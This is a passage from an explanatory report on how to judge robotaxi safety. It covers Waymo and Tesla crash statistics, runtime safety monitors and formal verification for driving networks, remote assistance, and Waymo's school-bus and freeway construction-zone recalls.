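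A more basic mistake is to mix units. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so the human figure must also count vehicles. Waymo gives US totals for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the first number would make the fleet look about 1.7 times worse than it is. In Fortune's report on Tesla's earlier robotaxi record of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, the fleet looked either four or eight times worse than people, depending on the human benchmark.

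The human benchmark also explains most of the difference between cities in how much Waymo reduces injuries. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although the cars perform about equally well in both.

All these comparisons use the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UN and British rules set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Insurance data are a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study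 by the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of people driving recent cars with modern safety systems. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury and 86% fewer for property damage. People who drive such cars are safer than average as a group, but some of them still drive drunk or text at the wheel.

### What independent researchers dispute

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles of driving.

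On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, even though IIHS selected the crashes independently. The 68% figure is lower mainly because it includes milder crashes, for which Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller. Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles showed the same pattern, with 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones.

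The two estimates differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though from a small sample. Part of the gap arises because IIHS and Waymo measured different outcomes, and the weighting by neighbourhood may explain some of the rest. IIHS's method may also make Waymo look worse by comparison, because it counts every Waymo crash that should be reported, while about half of all human crashes go unreported.

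IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system more than Waymo's results. The system requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Among the companies in its data, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. IIHS concluded that the federal system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless vehicles.

Researchers can learn something without mileage data from the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares each crash type's share of driverless crashes with its share of human drivers' crashes, for every company that files reports. If a fleet has few intersection crashes relative to its other crashes, it is probably good at intersections. But a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as a good fleet would have the same mix, so this method cannot show that a company's cars are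 safe.

Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven few miles so far. The record therefore supports a claim about safety on those streets but provides little evidence about safety on a snowy rural highway.

### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

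Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

The US rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Under the clean-record formula, a fleet must drive about 272 million miles without a death for 3/*n* to fall to that level. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that, and its record is not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A comparison that ignores fault has to include this crash, even if the Waymo was blameless. One death raises the requirement to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 572 million.

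Waymo's figures include three crashes that caused death or serious injury over 271.3 million miles. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, so even this low count cannot rule out an ordinary death rate. A car with 95% fewer of these crashes probably also kills fewer people, because many of the same events cause deaths and serious injuries. But that is an inference from other outcomes, and it would fail if the car had a rare but unusually deadly fault.

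The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It includes motorways and country roads, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. It also changes over time, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the death-free mileage needed to about 303 million.

In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths or injuries before self-driving cars went on sale. Human drivers in 2013 had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it was at least as safe, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a similar death rate to within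 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

Fleets have since grown far beyond what they assumed. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so 275 million miles would take it about 16 months. Eleven billion would still take about half a century, but that figure assumes a car only slightly safer than human drivers, and a larger difference can be demonstrated in far fewer miles. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the human rate used here, 572 million miles would give it a nearly 90% chance of demonstrating an improvement. At its current pace, it would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

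RAND's larger figures also rest on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which describes small counts badly. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo models for using it, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Any real claim about deaths will probably rest on counts in that range for the next few years.

### When old miles support new software

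Waymo's totals combine many software releases because dividing the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but someone deciding whether to approve the next release needs to know how safe that release is, which the combined totals don't measure.

Pooling miles from different software versions puts an upper limit only on their average injury rate, weighted by the miles each version drove. If Tesla installed a new version in its robotaxis and drove another 100,000 miles without an injury, the combined record would be 3.21 million injury-free miles, with an upper limit of 0.93 injuries per million miles. The limit for the new version alone would be about 30 per million, ten times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

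Tesla is planning such a change. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) describes the coming version 15 of Tesla's software as having roughly ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) as earlier versions. The new network may well drive better, but miles driven with the old one are not evidence that it does.

Miles driven on an old software release are evidence that a new one is safe if the new release is at least as safe in the situations the old one met, it drives in similar conditions, and the company counts harm in the same way. The crash record alone cannot establish any of these assumptions. Running the same tests on both releases can support the first, as can the history of past updates. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million, while its software changed many times.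 This suggests that its ordinary updates have not made the cars much worse on average, though it is weaker evidence about a new architecture.

Insurers have a standard way to combine a long old record with a short new one, called credibility weighting:

estimated rate = Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = n / (n + k)

Here *n* is the new mileage and *k* expresses how similar the old and new situations are. If *k* is 10 million miles, the first million miles of a new release get a weight of only 9%, and the old record gets the other 91%. If releases differ greatly, *k* should be much smaller, so that the new record soon gets most of the weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this kind of weighting to vehicles that move into new operating conditions. It is hard to choose *k* for a learned driver, and engineers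 have to estimate it from tests and from how much earlier releases differed.

### What an average can hide

A clean overall record may be weak evidence of safety in particular conditions, as Tesla's own breakdown shows. Of the 3.11 million miles, its cars drove 862,000 at night and 113,000 in rain. The upper limit on the injury rate is 3.5 per million miles at night and 26.5 in rain. Both limits are above the human average of 2.9, and the limit for rain is about nine times that average. The cars may drive well in rain, but they have driven too few miles in it to show this.

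Waymo's results also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, but this difference could be due to chance.

A fault can also be too rare to show up in the total. If Waymo's network misread one unusual road layout and injured someone there once every 50 million miles, the fault would account for about five of the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's record. It would add 0.02 to a rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles, which is well within the statistical uncertainty. But anyone who used that road regularly would face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

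Such a fault is more troubling in a fleet than in a person because every car runs the same software. One driver may misread a new kind of signal while others read it correctly, but if a network misreads it, every car running that network may make the same mistake as soon as a city installs the signal. The formulas above assume independent events at a constant rate, and a shared fault breaks both assumptions.

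Some faults do not appear in injury counts. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA has been examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, although none of the reported episodes involved a collision. A company has to look directly for such faults, as with passing a stopped school bus, even if its average safety record is good.

### What simulation adds, and when to believe it

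Simulation lets engineers test rare situations as often as they like. They can then combine the result with how often the situation occurs on real roads:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

Suppose recordings show that another driver cuts sharply in front of the car once every 100,000 miles, and the simulated car crashes in 2 of 1,000 such encounters. The estimate is then 0.02 such crashes per million miles. Measuring that rate on the road with any precision would take hundreds of millions of miles. But an error in either rate makes the estimate wrong by the same proportion, and the estimate leaves out conflicts that nobody has thought of.

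One way to look for dangerous failures is to simulate ordinary traffic until crashes occur. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that does this. In about 6,000 episodes with the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, it measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The planner received the correct positions of everything around it, so perception errors did not contribute to the crashes. Someone would have to compare the simulated crash rate with real driving by the same planner to know whether it is accurate.

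Engineers test a simulator's credibility by staging a manoeuvre on a track, reproducing it in simulation and comparing the results. If the simulated car stops 2 m short of a dummy, but simulated stopping distances are sometimes wrong by 3 m, the result does not show that the real car would stop in time. Engineers can also check whether simulated human drivers brake and leave gaps much as real ones do, and crash about as often. If a neural network drives the car, they also need to check the simulated camera images, since the network may react to flaws that a person would not notice.

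These checks are easier for common events, which have plenty of real examples, than for the rare crashes that make simulation attractive. A simulator that reproduces ordinary braking well may still inaccurately simulate a child running out between parked cars.

Waymo has used simulation to address deaths more directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car would not repeat many deadly human mistakes. But every case was a crash that people had caused, so the study could not reveal deaths that only a machine would cause. Waymo says that driving without a human exposes situations that simulation and supervised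 testing may not capture. The company has an interest in saying so because it has the most driverless miles, but the Chandler study illustrates why it is probably right.

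## Can a second system keep an unexplained driver within limits?

Engineers can work out whether a car could stop before hitting something on its path without knowing why the driving model chose that path. Many designs therefore include a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model's proposed path and can reject or replace it. If the monitor is simple enough to understand, part of the safety argument no longer depends on the opaque model. Guan and colleagues report that many end-to-end systems retain safety filters of this kind, but they also list safety assurance at runtime as an open problem.

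### From proposal to safe stop

Several times a second, the driving model proposes a path or a command. The monitor checks the proposal against physical limits, such as how hard the car can brake or turn, and against traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out. If it fails, the monitor substitutes a safe alternative, such as the same path at a lower speed. If the car cannot continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop.

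That last step is difficult because a car moving fast may have no safe way to stop. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that avoids this by always keeping an escape path. The planner accepts a new plan only if the car could still reach safety from the next step, whatever other road users do within the range of movements the planner has calculated for them. If it finds no such plan, the car follows the escape path saved earlier. For example, a car approaching a parked van could continue only at a speed that would let it stop if someone stepped out from behind the van.

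The car then has an escape at every step, provided it starts in a safe state and the calculated range includes everything other road users actually do. In practice, the range includes only what they could do while obeying traffic rules, presumably because a car that allowed for every violation could hardly move. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, defines a valid emergency plan as one that stays within safe states until the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and then keeps it there. Some systems offer a weaker guarantee. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system that plans its own recovery manoeuvres, the car brakes if no path passes the check, but the braking itself does not have to pass. Braking is probably the best response to an obstacle ahead, but it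 could cause a crash if a lorry is close behind.

### One check in numbers

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, give a formula for the smallest safe gap behind a moving vehicle:

gap = v² / 2a − u² / 2b + vt

Here *v* is the car's speed and *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *a* and *b* are their braking rates, and *t* is the delay before the car's brakes respond.

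Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) behind a van travelling at 10 m/s. Both can brake at 5 m/s², and the car's brakes take half a second to respond. If the van brakes to a stop, it travels 10 m. The car travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake and another 22.5 m while braking, so the safe gap is 20 m. If the actual gap is 15 m and the model proposes to keep its speed, the monitor makes the car brake.

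An assessor can repeat this calculation by hand without knowing anything about the model, but the result is accurate only if the inputs are. On a wet road that halved both braking rates, the safe gap would be 32.5 m. If the sensors overestimated the van's speed by 2 m/s on a dry road, the monitor would accept a gap of 15.6 m, more than 4 m too short.

A clear rule can also be bad at detecting danger. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm if another road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. They applied it to 100 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving. The rule flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe plans, but also 33 of the 91 safe ones.

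### A guard made of five rules

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a complete guard from such formulas and attached it to the end-to-end driving network TransFuser v6 without retraining the network. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians in the car's path or about to enter it, and how sharply the car may steer at its current speed. If the network's command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest permitted command. If several rules limit the same control, the strictest applies. Engineers can trace every intervention to a rule, which they cannot do for the network's own decisions.

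The researchers tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same rare hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts while the other changes them. With the guard, the car cleanly completed 81.3% of the unfamiliar routes, up from 70.7%, and 92.3% of the familiar routes, down from 93.3%. The table shows the changes as shares of routes.

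| Event | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

With only 300 runs on each set of routes, the difference in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance. The researchers also took the unguarded network's scores from a public leaderboard and ran only the guarded version themselves, so differences between the two set-ups may account for some of the improvement. Other collisions fell enough that the guard probably did help, though it also slowed the car.

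None of the five rules concerns school buses. If no child was in or near the car's path, the guard would let the car drive past a stopped bus with its red lights flashing. Engineers could add a rule for this, but they would have to think of the case first, as they do with hand-written driving code.

The rules can also leave the car with no permitted command. In one test, this happened after the network steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the car would have been standing in front of oncoming traffic. The guard could not plan a way out because it can only restrict the network's commands.

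A third weakness is that the guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is checking. Radar is a partly separate source, and it let the guard brake for a painted wall that the network had mistaken for open road. But radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the guard cannot enforce a red light that the network has missed.

### When the checker is also a neural network

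The validation layer in Waymo's robotaxis is also a runtime monitor. Waymo calls it independent and describes it as "a separate, AI-based safety system". It checks paths against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo presents it as a hard backstop against the black-box failures of end-to-end models.

A monitor needs at least one machine-learned component to enforce some traffic rules. A formula can calculate a stopping distance, but it cannot tell from camera images whether a school bus is flashing its lights or a police officer is waving the car through.

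However, using a learned checker weakens the main reason to trust a monitor, which is that engineers can read it. An assessor would have to test the checker much as they test the driving model, by counting its mistakes. The checker's task is easier, since it only has to recognise a bad path rather than find a good one. Engineers can also test it separately on thousands of paths they know to be dangerous. Waymo's descriptions of the layer include no results from such tests and no figure for how often it rejects a path on the road.

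The benefit also depends on whether the checker and the driver make the same mistakes. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path in one of every 10,000 difficult situations, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million difficult situations. But suppose half of the dangerous paths arise because the perception system they share has missed a pedestrian, and the checker misses all of those. A dangerous path then gets through about once in 20,000 situations, so the checker only halves the risk.

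Waymo says the foundation model behind the driver also produces "signals for trajectory validation", but does not say how much the validation layer relies on them. Even if the layer is separate software, it could get its information about the street from the same source as the driver. An assessor would need to know which parts the two share before giving the word "independent" much weight in a safety case.

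### Comparing the path with the stated reason

A monitor can also check the written reasons that driving VLAs give. Yu and colleagues built one that raises an alarm if the path does not carry out the manoeuvre described in the text. This check can work even if the text does not faithfully explain the decision, but the text must describe something the car should do.

The researchers used a detailed map to give the monitor the car's position relative to its lane, so that the monitor would not treat a bend in the road as a manoeuvre. A second AI model then scored how well the text matched the path.

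The most accurate version used Claude Opus 5.5 as this second model. It caught 21 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of 74 matching pairs. It was less precise as a safety check because many mismatches are harmless. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched their text, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would have passed them.

Most versions were also too slow. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the second model, a typical check took 3.75 seconds, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 56 m. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. In a test with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of alarms that were correct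 from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

Yu and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether acting on its alarms would make a car safer. They also tested it only on texts that people had already judged reliable. A car on the road would have nobody to judge the texts, and the monitor would pass a path that exactly followed a mistaken reason.

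### Proving what a network does between tests

Formal verification is done on the driving network itself, before anyone installs it in a car. It proves that the network's output stays within a limit for every input in a defined range, including untested inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied it to four small networks that steer a simulated car in *Testing Between the Test Cases*.

They took pairs of images from the same spot, for example one in clear weather and one in fog, and defined every blend between the two:

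image(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), where s runs from 0 to 1

A test drive uses a single strength of fog. Bound propagation, the verification method, passes a range of fog strengths through the network's layers at once and calculates limits that the steering cannot exceed, though they may be wider than the steering's true range. If these limits are acceptable, the steering is acceptable at every fog strength in the range.

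The researchers used the width of the lane to work out how much steering error was acceptable. The car had 0.67 m to spare on each side and drove at a constant 20 mph. They assumed an error would last 1.85 seconds. In that time, a steady steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up the spare room.

One network, trained only in clear conditions, steered worst at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. On a simulated main road in a city, full-strength fog shifted its average steering by 69% of the limit, but fog at 41% strength shifted it by 101%. Low sun shifted it by 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. The network also left its lane in test drives in both conditions, which the researchers treat as support for the method. But those drives used full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated shift was within the limit, so the results at intermediate strengths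 do not directly explain the failures.

The method also failed to certify a network that had driven safely in fog and at night. No single strength of fog pushed this network over the limit. It went over only when the researchers varied the strength from one point on the road to the next in the worst possible pattern, which real fog may never do.

This kind of proof covers only a small part of driving. The networks used one camera and controlled only steering. The researchers left out rain because the simulator renders it partly at random, and real thin fog may not look like a blend of a clear image and a foggy one. The proof also takes more computation as networks grow. The largest network in the study had about 100,000 artificial neurons, while Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters. The method might soon be useful for a small backup system that keeps a car in its lane, but it is far from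 being usable on a model that drives a robotaxi.

### Limits on where and when the car drives

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the car may not cross. A company can tighten it when a problem appears, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving in November 2026.

Weather limits are harder to enforce because the weather can change during a trip, and the company or the car has to judge how bad it is. The steering experiment suggests that the thickest fog is not always the most dangerous for a neural network. The network's steering shifted most in thinner fog, which a ban on driving in dense fog would not have covered.

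### What remote staff can do in time

In remote assistance, a car that is uncertain how to proceed can request help from a person elsewhere, who gives it information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer the car's queries and can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the suggestion.

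Remote assistants cannot prevent an imminent crash. Signals typically take 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. A complete answer from an assistant takes seconds, and a car at 15 m/s travels 45 m in three seconds. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

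The car therefore has to remain safe if nobody answers. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck that gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told him that its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact. Waymo's staff cannot steer a car, but they have a tool for moving a stopped one off a fast road at 2 mph, which they had used only in training at the time of its letter. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). All seven companies that the office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the vehicles depend on human help.

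All seven also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which that safeguard failed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

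The car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overriding the answer. A fixed rule that kept the car stopped while the stop arms were out might have helped, but only if the car could reliably detect the arms. A company can reduce the risk from a single mistaken answer by asking a second person, although this takes longer and needs more staff.

### When stopping is the hazard

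On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars first asked remote staff for confirmation, the requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and one official described fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, 2026).

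It was reasonable for any one car to ask for confirmation, and tests of a single car would not have revealed the problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. That should prevent some of the stops, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions.

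Stopped cars also need someone to move them. At a city hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that they relied too much on emergency crews for this, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith says a car is arguably only at Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under that standard, a fallback system would need a path out of traffic, and a guard that can only restrict the driving model's commands cannot supply one.

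## What happens when the car fails and the cause is hard to find?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses more often. Waymo identified a cause and updated its software. A year later the US regulator, NHTSA, was investigating why the incidents had continued. California had also banned the cars from its freeways because they were still entering construction zones months after an update meant to prevent it. Much of the detail is public because a company that recalls a vehicle in the United States must file an account of the defect and the remedy. A software recall rarely requires a workshop visit, since Waymo can send the cars an over-the-air update, a software change delivered wirelessly.

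### The school bus recall

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not cause cars to drive on while a school bus's lights were still flashing until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the road.

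Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this incident, the first it knows of, through its own monitoring. A video from Atlanta made another public. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in October, that car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off.

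That month Waymo's engineers looked into the rising number of incidents and identified the priority-vehicle problem. A company committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, and Waymo received a request to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said its recent updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The formal filing five days later covered 3,067 vehicles.

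Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, five other vehicles also passed the same bus, according to the NTSB. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps to judge how serious the defect was, but it doesn't show whether the update had fixed it.

Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 23 incidents by late January and said they had continued after the recall. The incident of 12 January, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, had a different cause from those in Waymo's filing, so Waymo's update could have worked as intended without preventing it.

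### How much the regulator's new query proves

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a remedy worked, and opening one does not mean it has found that the remedy failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason for this one, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

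The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority came after it, because the period after the update was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while there were roughly 35 weeks of school between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If nearly all the earlier incidents happened in those nine weeks, and NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the weekly rate could have fallen by almost three-quarters with most incidents still coming after the update. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled in that time, so the rate per mile could have fallen further. But the incidents after the update show that it did not end the behaviour.

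Waymo's reply is fairly strong evidence of improvement if police and school districts kept watching as closely as before. Its cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, they would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026. Receiving none suggests, by the clean-record formula used earlier for injuries, that the rate fell by more than 90%. However, a citation requires someone to record the car and report it, and the incident of 22 September 2025 did not lead to one.

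NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026, before further changes made them less frequent. In that case, those changes produced much of the reduction that Waymo had expected from the recall update. Outsiders cannot check this, because NHTSA's notice withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). They would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to state that number for each vehicle.

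### The construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company then restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

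Waymo said that in the May entries, the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs. The first requires changing how much weight a car gives to the cones it detects, and the second requires improving its ability to detect them. Waymo did not say which fault affected which cars.

The update addressed both possibilities and also made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This is a sensible precaution when the cause is uncertain, because slowing down reduces the danger even if the car should not be there. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction, and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation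 on 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo later reported eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The company cut back its freeway operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closed lane on 9 November. These were probably the three that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described in a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

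On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in other states too. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo could apparently meet this condition by showing how its cars behave, without explaining how the network recognises a cone.

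Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. These incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, so a fleet's average safety can improve even while one dangerous fault keeps recurring.

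The published accounts mention no entries between 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, the update would have seemed successful for three months. The later incidents could have come from more driving near construction, a new software release or a cause the update never addressed. Each cause would need a different response, and Waymo has not publicly said which one was responsible.

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over hand signals. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car stopped for a police officer's signal on 8 May 2026, but other traffic blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had similarly lost track of what it saw moments earlier. Waymo finished installing an update for the hand-signal problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times'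 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### What investigators can get from the car

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of information such as speed and braking when it detects a crash. A recorder that saved data only after a crash would have missed all the incidents in the school bus recall. A self-driving car therefore also has to save recordings of events such as hard braking, a request for remote help or a possible traffic violation. Longer recordings help investigators but create a privacy problem because they capture more passers-by.

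NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) illustrates what investigators need. For each school bus incident without a crash, the agency asked Waymo for all video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, including video of any remote assistance. It also asked for the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements, shown in sync with the video, and for the exact software version, which investigators need to connect a failure with a particular update.

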